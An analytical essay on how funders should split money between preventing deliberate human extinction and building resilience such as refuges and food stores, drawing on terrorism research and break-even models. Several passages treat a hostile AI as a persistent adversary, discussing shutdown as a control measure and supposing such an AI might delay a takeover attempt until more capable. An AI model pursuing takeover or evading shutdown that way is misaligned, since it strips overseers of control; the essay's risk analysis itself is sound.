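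Even if attackers switch methods one-for-one, the amount of harm may change. If protection against one method of causing extinction led an attacker to a method that could not reach everyone, the number of attacks would stay the same but the extinction risk would fall. A funder should therefore worry about substitution mainly when the alternative could also kill everyone.

There is some direct evidence that denial works poorly against committed attackers. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) analysed 828 hijacking attempts from before 1986. Attempts became less frequent after airports introduced metal detectors and put police at passenger checkpoints, but Dugan and colleagues found this effect only for non-terrorist hijackers. The policies had no significant effect on how often terrorists attempted hijackings or how often they succeeded.

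This result seems to conflict with the fall in terrorist hijackings that Enders and Sandler found. However, the studies used different data and classified attacks differently. Terrorist hijackings were also rare, which makes a real effect hard to detect. Only five in the data that Dugan and colleagues used started from American airports. The evidence is therefore consistent with weak deterrence of terrorists, but does not show that deterrence failed.

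Other evidence suggests that terrorists are less calculating than game theory assumes. *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* draws on the work of the political scientist Max Abrahms, who studied 28 well-known terrorist campaigns and found that none achieved its stated policy goals by attacking civilians. Abrahms also cites a larger study by other researchers, in which only 4% of 648 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006 obtained their strategic demands. Groups also turn down favourable compromises, change their political aims and fight rivals who share their platform. Abrahms concludes that many people join for companionship more than for politics. The essay also reports that one would-be suicide bomber flew to Detroit instead of Houston or Chicago because the ticket was cheaper.

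These findings mostly concern whether terrorism is a sensible way to reach political goals. A group can be foolish to take up violence and still be good at avoiding metal detectors, and even the man who chose the cheaper ticket was responding to price. For extinction risk, the evidence gives reason to expect that many attempts would be incompetent. It is less reassuring about the rare attacker able to kill everyone, since that ability would probably take planning and patience that most of these groups lacked. The sample also includes only people, so it is a poor guide to an AI adversary.

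### What to disclose

Zhuang and Bier conclude that a defender should generally publicize its protective investments, because it gains from moving first. Brown and Cox likewise suggest that credible information about countermeasures can make attacks less attractive. The hijacking study is consistent with this. Metal detectors, which every passenger could see, reduced attempts overall, but stricter screening introduced about 18 months earlier mostly had no detectable effect. Dugan and colleagues suggest that would-be hijackers may not have known about the screening, although the policies came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

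In later models, secrecy is sometimes the better choice for the defender. Mathews and Lowenberg cite work, some of it by Zhuang and Bier themselves, in which concealment can be best when neither side knows the other's capabilities or efforts. In another model, concealment is preferable when the defender values several targets about equally. Mathews and Lowenberg also note that a heavily guarded site might attract terrorists who want the prestige of attacking it successfully.

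The example with plans A and B shows how information can deter some attacks yet make a successful one more likely. If the attacker can find out whether each plan would work, there is a 28% chance of discovering that both would fail and giving up. Brown and Cox call this case the lowest risk to the defender. It does produce the fewest attacks, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds because the attacker knows which plan will work. Before any defence, the chance of a successful attack is therefore 72%, compared with 60% if the attacker learns nothing useful.

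A funder can compare how much publishing information about a refuge deters attackers with how much it helps them. Suppose an attack would have a 20% chance of defeating a refuge whose location is secret and a 30% chance if the location were public. Publishing the location is worthwhile only if it prevents more than a third of attempts, which is unlikely if the prospect of failure barely deters the attackers. If publishing the design and test results would raise the chance from 20% to only 21%, that would need to prevent about 5% of attempts. Publishing them might be worthwhile even without deterrence, because outside engineers could find faults and other groups could copy the design.

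In the sequential game, the attacker sees the defences only after the defender has built them. But a real refuge may take years to finish, and if the defender announces it early, an attacker learns how long the present weakness will last. The defender can avoid this by keeping the refuge secret until it works, though a publicly funded programme may not have that option.

### From terrorism to extinction

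Some results from terrorism research apply better to deliberate extinction than to terrorism. Governments and terrorists often value targets differently, and Mathews and Lowenberg devote much of their analysis to the consequences. But an attacker who wants extinction and a defender who wants to prevent it value the same outcome in exactly opposite ways. Shan and Zhuang's simplifying assumption that both sides value targets equally is therefore more reasonable here, as is the advice to reduce the most dangerous route first.

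The benefits of diverting an attacker are less likely to apply to human extinction. A government can gain by protecting a capital city well enough that terrorists attack somewhere less important. An attacker seeking human extinction has no less important target to switch to, so diversion helps only if it leads the attacker to a less effective method or a lesser aim. Much of the argument for advertising defences rests on deterrence or diversion, and it weakens for the same reason.

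Zhuang and Bier found that protecting targets against terrorism becomes less cost-effective as the number of targets grows, because a terrorist needs to hit only one and can move to those with less protection. This conclusion reverses when the attacker wants extinction. They have to defeat every refuge that could restart humanity, so adding refuges makes their task harder.

Under the formula from the worked example, a single refuge with a defence of 25 fails 39% of the time against an attacker with 16 units of effort. The same defence could instead be divided among three refuges, each able to restart humanity by itself.

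| Attacker | Refuges fail independently | Refuges stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Must divide 16 units among all three | 6% | 39% |
| Can use all 16 units against each in turn | 28% | 66% |

The first row is closer to a one-time attacker and the second to a persistent one. Three small refuges beat one large one in either row if their failures are independent. If the small refuges share a fatal weakness, they are no better than the large one against the one-time attacker and much worse against the persistent one. The comparison also assumes that a third of the money buys a third of the defence, which may be false if each refuge needs its own power supply, staff and minimum population.

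## Dividing the budget between prevention and resilience

Once a funder has estimated how attackers would respond, it should fund whichever of prevention or resilience removes more total extinction risk per dollar after that response. The estimate for a resilience measure should count every hazard it helps against, including natural disasters and accidents, while prevention usually reduces only one kind of threat.

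Cotton-Barratt and colleagues thought it would be straightforward to extend their model to dividing money between risks, but they did not do so. An analyst would write p = c × g × e for each risk and assume how each factor responds to spending. A rough version needs only two groups of risks and an estimate of how much each spending option reduces the risk in each group.

### A break-even example

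Suppose non-deliberate hazards carry a 0.1% risk of extinction and deliberate threats carry a 1% risk. These figures, like the rest of the example, are illustrative. The same sum of money can buy either of two programmes:

- resilience, which cuts non-deliberate risk by 20% and deliberate risk by 20% × k, where k is the carry-over factor
- prevention, which cuts deliberate risk by 5% and does nothing about other hazards

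Prevention removes 5% of 1%, or 0.05 percentage points. Resilience removes 0.02 points of non-deliberate risk and 0.2 × k points of deliberate risk. The two are equal when

0.02 + 0.2k = 0.05

which gives k = 0.15. Resilience is the better buy if k is higher than that. If attackers respond to the prevention programme by switching methods, and this halves its effect, prevention removes only 0.025 points and the threshold falls to 0.025.

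More generally, let r be the cut that resilience makes in non-deliberate risk and v the cut that prevention makes in deliberate risk after attackers respond. With R_n and R_d as the two starting risks, the threshold is

k = v / r − R_n / R_d

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Threshold for k |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Substitution halves prevention's effect | 0.025 |
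| Prevention cuts deliberate risk by 10% | 0.40 |
| Resilience cuts non-deliberate risk by 10% | 0.40 |
| Resilience cuts non-deliberate risk by 4% | 1.15 |
| Non-deliberate risk is 0.01% | 0.24 |
| Deliberate risk is 10% | 0.24 |
| Deliberate risk is 0.4% | 0 |

The division of the budget depends most on how effective the two programmes are. Raising the deliberate threat tenfold moves the threshold only from 0.15 to 0.24, and no estimate of the threat, however high, could push it past 0.25. This helps because analysts know less about the size of the threat than about any other input. The size of the threat still matters for deciding whether to spend the money at all.

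The value of k determines which inputs could change whether prevention or resilience reduces risk more. If k is 0.5, resilience removes 0.12 points, and prevention would have to cut deliberate risk by more than 12% to do better. If k is 0.1, resilience removes 0.04 points and prevention does slightly better. The two would then be equal if substitution took away a fifth of prevention's effect.

The mix of attackers can also change the answer. Suppose k is 0.5 for one-time attacks and 0.05 for persistent adversaries. The overall k then stays above 0.15 as long as persistent adversaries account for less than about 78% of deliberate risk. So two funders who agree on every cost could choose differently if one worries mainly about terrorists and the other about a hostile AI.

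The rule applies to the next sum of money, not the whole budget. Suppose k is 0.3 and each round of spending on either resilience or prevention achieves half as much as the round before. The first round of resilience removes 0.08 points and the second 0.04, while the first round of prevention removes 0.05 and the second 0.025. A funder with enough money for three rounds should buy resilience, then prevention, then resilience again.

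### Limiting capacity and blocking routes

Some kinds of prevention remain more effective than others when attackers switch methods. Programmes that limit attackers' capacity, for example by breaking up a group or cutting off its money, make every method harder. Others block only one method, so attackers may still be able to use another.

Suppose an attacker can choose among three methods, with a 5%, 4% and 1% chance of causing extinction. If a programme closes off the best method, the attacker switches to the second, and the chance of extinction falls from 5% to 4%, a cut of 20%. An analyst who assumed that the attacker would never switch would credit the programme with a cut of 100%. A programme that reduced capacity enough to make every method 30% less likely to succeed would lower the chance to 3.5%, so it would be the better choice even though it closed off none of the methods.

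Blocking methods of attack is more worthwhile when a funder can block all the effective ones. In this example, blocking the two most effective methods cuts the risk by 80%. A foundation that can afford to block only one of them should therefore find out whether someone else is working on the other.

The distinction matters most when k is low. In the earlier model of a refuge facing an adversary that takes 20 years to stop, k was 0.12. At that value, the resilience programme in the break-even example removes 0.044 points, which is less than the 0.05 removed by prevention that limits capacity but more than the 0.025 removed by prevention that loses half its effect to substitution.

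Some spending is broader than either kind of prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a spectrum from defending against one risk, such as by deflecting asteroids, to reducing underlying factors that weaken many defences at once. Their example of such a factor is regional war, which could hinder global cooperation even if it never escalated. An attacker cannot easily get round greater global cooperation, but it is hard to estimate how much extinction risk a given peace programme would remove.

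### The argument for spending most on prevention

Grilo, who estimated the cost of the permanent bunker, expects the best budget to spend more on prevention than on response, and more on response than on resilience. Grilo (2024), *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future*, argues that the earlier layers deal with milder events, which happen far more often.

Grilo's model uses the ratio between the world's population at the start and end of a year, so a ratio of 1,000 means that one person in a thousand is left. Grilo assumes that the value of saving a life rises in proportion to this ratio, that the cost of saving one stays the same, and that the ratio follows a power law fitted to the superforecasters' estimates from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. At a ratio of 1,000, the probability density multiplied by the value of a life is 35% of what it is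 in a normal year, or 12% with Grilo's own lower estimate of extinction risk.

A commenter on Grilo's essay pointed out that real measures work over a range of catastrophe sizes, while a probability density describes a single exact size. Comparing ranges instead is enough to reverse the essay's result. For example, one measure might save a life if the population falls to between a tenth and a hundredth of its former size, and another might save a life if it falls to between a ten-thousandth and a hundred-thousandth. Under the same power law, the second kind of fall is 35% as likely as the first in a given year. But each life saved in it is worth 1,000 times as much, so the second measure does about 350 times as much good for the same cost. In reply, Grilo accepted that ranges might be the better way to compare measures against war, and said that cost-effectiveness analyses should decide what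 to prioritise.

Cotton-Barratt objected to the power law itself, arguing that the very largest events are often bigger than it predicts because a different mechanism produces them. A powerful new technology could be such a mechanism. Grilo replied that very large solar storms and wars seem to be rarer than a power law predicts. Cotton-Barratt answered that there are no data on catastrophes that wipe out a large fraction of humanity.

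Grilo's evidence best fits non-deliberate hazards and ordinary wars. A one-time attempt at extinction looks much more like Cotton-Barratt's separate mechanism, because most attackers in the historical record were not trying to kill everyone. A smooth curve is even less plausible for a persistent adversary, which would have no reason to stop when 99.9% of people were dead. Spending mostly on prevention may still be right against such an adversary, but only because resilience does so little to stop it.

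A better argument for Grilo's ordering is that prevention also averts catastrophes that humanity would survive. Cotton-Barratt noted in the same discussion that the 2020 paper considered only extinction, and agreed that society should lean further towards response and especially prevention, because they protect many other things people value. Suppose one global catastrophe in ten ends in extinction and the other nine each kill half of humanity. If prevention lowers extinction risk by 0.05 percentage points by stopping such catastrophes from starting, it also lowers the risk of a survivable one by 0.45 points. That saves about 18 million lives in expectation, almost none of which a refuge would save. A government should count those lives, so it should spend more on prevention than the break-even example implies.

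### Beckstead's alternative to refuges

Beckstead ended his study of refuges by conjecturing that three other uses of money would do more to prevent a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The first was conventional biosecurity and nuclear security, the second was adding to the skills, capital and food that survivors would need, and the third was testing ways to expand food production quickly. Only the first is prevention and the other two build resilience, so his argument was against refuges in particular.

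Beckstead did not argue for this conjecture in detail, but the rest of the paper suggests a reason. He thought it extremely likely that more than one person in 10,000 would survive a social collapse, or more than 820,000 people today. A refuge for 100 people would add very little to their numbers, tools or food.

Suppose those survivors have a 99% chance of rebuilding without help. A refuge that never failed could raise that chance to 100% for $2 billion. If spending $100 million on seeds and farming skills raised the chance to 99.1%, the refuge would cost twice as much per unit of risk removed.

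The conjecture is strongest for natural disasters. Beckstead notes that, over tens of millions of years, our pre-human ancestors survived many supervolcanic eruptions like Toba's 74,000 years ago. Some people would therefore probably survive another one, and what they could do afterwards would matter more than having a few more survivors.

Recovery capacity would also help after most one-time attacks. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone outside prepared shelters would be an exception, since nobody outside would be left to rebuild. Neither refuges nor recovery capacity would help much against a persistent adversary, so prevention is the remaining option. Beckstead's list of preventive work covers biological and nuclear threats but not AI, and a funder who follows his reasoning today should add AI.

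Beckstead considered only one catastrophe at a time, reasoning that independent catastrophes would very rarely coincide. However, one catastrophe can cause another, as when war leads to famine. This strengthens the case for food and farming skills, which are useful after almost any combination of disasters.

### A backup that does not depend on predicting the attack

Snyder-Beattie, who drew up the four-part plan against biological catastrophes, also thinks prevention should be a top priority. The plan is a backup in case prevention fails. An alternative is to list the pathogens that might threaten humanity and develop a treatment for each. Snyder-Beattie considers this sensible for natural diseases but hopeless against a determined attacker, because nobody could be confident the list was complete. Mirror bacteria, for example, would probably have been missing from most lists.

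Filters and detection systems don't require a list of specific threats, because any pathogen that threatens everybody has to enter people's bodies and spread. Prevention that blocks particular routes depends on correctly forecasting what attackers will try, so it should lose more of its effectiveness than a good respirator does when attackers switch to another route.

On Snyder-Beattie's figures, biological threats carry a 1% risk of extinction and $1 billion would halve it, so each one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk would cost $200,000. On the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.01%, the price rises to $20 million, still below the $30 million for Grilo's bunker. But most of the $1 billion would go on respirators for American workers and on detection, and halving the risk for the whole world would cost more. If that cost $10 billion, the price would be $2 million on Snyder-Beattie's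 risk estimate and $200 million on the superforecasters'. The bunker would then be the better buy on the superforecasters' estimate, if it works as well as Grilo assumed.

The equipment would help most against a one-time biological attack, little against a persistent adversary, and not at all against a nuclear war. A funder who buys it is therefore predicting that the attack will be biological, even though the plan doesn't require forecasting which pathogen an attacker would use.

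Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply similar reasoning to AI as a whole. They want a broad portfolio of defences in which alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, is only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part today. They want it to become central, partly because they expect highly capable AI models to remain widely available, which would limit what controlling access to them could achieve.

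If AI models make the tools for an attack more widely available, prevention that relies on keeping those tools from attackers will lose value over time. In the break-even example, reducing prevention's effect from 5% to 3% lowers the threshold for k from 0.15 to 0.05. But k might also fall, because the same models could make attackers better at defeating a refuge. The balance shifts towards resilience only if prevention weakens faster than the refuges and stockpiles do.

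Kapoor and colleagues define resilience broadly enough to include institutional reform, and do not compare the costs of particular measures. They also expect human and organisational limits to slow AI's effects on society, and criticise the view that a superintelligence would overcome those limits. Their argument therefore applies best to people who misuse AI in one-time attacks. A funder who worries mainly about a persistent AI adversary has less reason to accept it.

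### Whether resilience could deter a hostile AI

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development, which is contentious, or solving alignment, which may not be technically possible in time. He also argues that resilience could deter an AI system from trying to take control.

He uses the word for two kinds of work. The first is engineering that keeps it possible to regain control of an AI system, such as making sure people can always shut down power stations by hand. This is mostly response in the three-layer framework. The second is preparing society for the harm that such a shutdown would cause, by securing supplies of food, medicine and power. Only the second overlaps with stockpiles and resilient foods.

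Prevention and resilience are connected, because leaders might hesitate to order a shutdown that they expected to cause mass hunger. A food reserve could make them more willing to order it. In the earlier refuge model, an adversary that took 20 years to stop had a 91% chance of causing extinction first. If confidence in the food supply led leaders to cut that delay to two years, the chance would fall to 50%. A food reserve might therefore have a much higher k against this kind of adversary than its direct effect on survival suggests, though nobody has shown that reserves would influence such a decision.

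Resilience could therefore help deter an AI system from trying to take control. The system would be less certain of the outcome if society could withstand the attempt and leaders could credibly threaten a shutdown. Gruetzemacher limits this claim to AI systems that deliberately work against human control. The claim gives no reason to expect fewer natural disasters or accidents, and the threat of a network shutdown would not deter a terrorist who has already released a pathogen.

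The uncertainty might lead a hostile AI to wait until it was more capable rather than give up. The delay would be valuable if people used it to find and fix the problem. Gruetzemacher does not measure the deterrent effect, so a cautious funder should first compare prevention and resilience without counting deterrence, then check whether giving it some credit would change the decision.

Political ease matters because a programme reduces risk only if it is adopted. Suppose a campaign to slow AI development has a 5% chance of success and would cut the risk of deliberate extinction by 20%, while a resilience campaign has a 50% chance of success and would cut it by 3%. The expected cuts are 1% and 1.5%, so the resilience campaign is better if both cost the same.

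However, there is little evidence that resilience is politically easy. Gruetzemacher himself says that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe, that the engineering programme would need significant resources, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage it. Governments may have overlooked the issue so far, and an inexpensive campaign for food reserves in one country would help to show whether that is why they have not acted.

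### How funders divide the money now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that known investments in resilience to AI are small compared with the potential scale of the risks. One cause is that the benefits are spread across society, so each organisation has little reason to pay for resilience. AI developers also bear only part of the cost of the risks they create.

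For comparison, private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024, and OpenAI's Stargate infrastructure project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. These figures show how much the industry can raise, but not how funders divide money between resilience and prevention. Bengio and colleagues also found little evidence that most resilience measures work against AI risks, so a funding gap alone does not prove that more spending would improve safety much.

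The largest commitments are hard to interpret. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024. Its plans include preparation for natural and AI-enabled biological threats, but also medical research, jobs and community programmes. In October 2025 the foundation had pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience, but WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that it gave no time frame.

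OpenAI itself made a separate commitment in September 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the money will help protect essential services from cyberattacks, starting in the United States. This spending is mainly for prevention and response, but it could also help survivors if it kept power and water running in a wider crisis.

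| Commitment | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | $25 billion, no time frame | Health and AI resilience |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | At least $1 billion | Life sciences, jobs, communities and AI resilience |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | $1 billion | Cyberdefence of essential services |
| OpenAI, earlier pledge | $50 million | AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity |
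| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Safeguarding societal systems |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Research on labelling AI-generated media, and public education |

The stated purposes do not include refuges, food stores or help with rebuilding. Some of the OpenAI Foundation's biological work could pay for respirators or detection, but counting all $25 billion as protection against extinction would greatly overstate the amount. In nuclear philanthropy, too, very little money has gone to measures that would take effect after the first weapon explodes.

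When nobody knows which measures work, Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* advises donors to favour neglected strategies and to spread their money across several. The reasoning depends on diminishing returns. Suppose prevention has received $10 billion and resilience $100 million, and that each doubling of spending cuts the risk of deliberate extinction by 5% for prevention and 0.5% for resilience. A further $100 million would double resilience spending and cut the risk by 0.5%. The same money would raise prevention spending by only 1% and cut the risk by about 0.07%. It would therefore reduce the risk about seven times as much if spent on resilience, even though doubling resilience spending is only a tenth as effective as doubling prevention spending.

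If resilience would have no effect against a particular adversary, its neglect is not a reason to spend more on it. Past budgets can also make response look more neglected than it is, because governments would spend heavily once a catastrophe began. That money could pay for masks and food, but it would come too late for a refuge that takes years to build.

### A checklist for the comparison

Before choosing between two proposals, a funder should check for four common errors.

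1. Double counting. Two measures that each halve the same risk remove 75% of it together, not 100%. A stock of respirators can serve both response and resilience, but its total benefit should appear only once. The same goes for deterrence: an analyst who has already included it in k should not also reduce the expected number of attacks.

2. Using averages as margins. Suppose a programme has spent $1 billion and removed 100 in a million of extinction risk, or one in a million for every $10 million. If its latest $100 million removed only two in a million, the current price is at least $50 million. A new measure that costs $20 million for each one-in-a-million reduction is the better buy, despite looking twice as expensive as the old programme's average.

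3. Fixed attack probabilities. The analyst should work out each option with no response from the attacker, a partial response and a full one. In the break-even example, full substitution leaves prevention with no benefit, and resilience wins even if k is zero. Resilience needs the same test. If a refuge made leaders careless and raised deliberate risk from 1% to 1.02%, it would cancel the whole benefit against non-deliberate hazards.

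4. Ignoring upkeep. A refuge that costs $200 million to build and $40 million a year to run costs $1 billion over 20 years. Counting only construction makes it look five times as cost-effective as it is. If the resilience programme in the break-even example contained this error, the same sum would really buy a 4% cut instead of 20%, and the threshold for k would rise from 0.15 to 1.15. Prevention has running costs too, such as inspectors' salaries, and the comparison should cover the same number of years for both.
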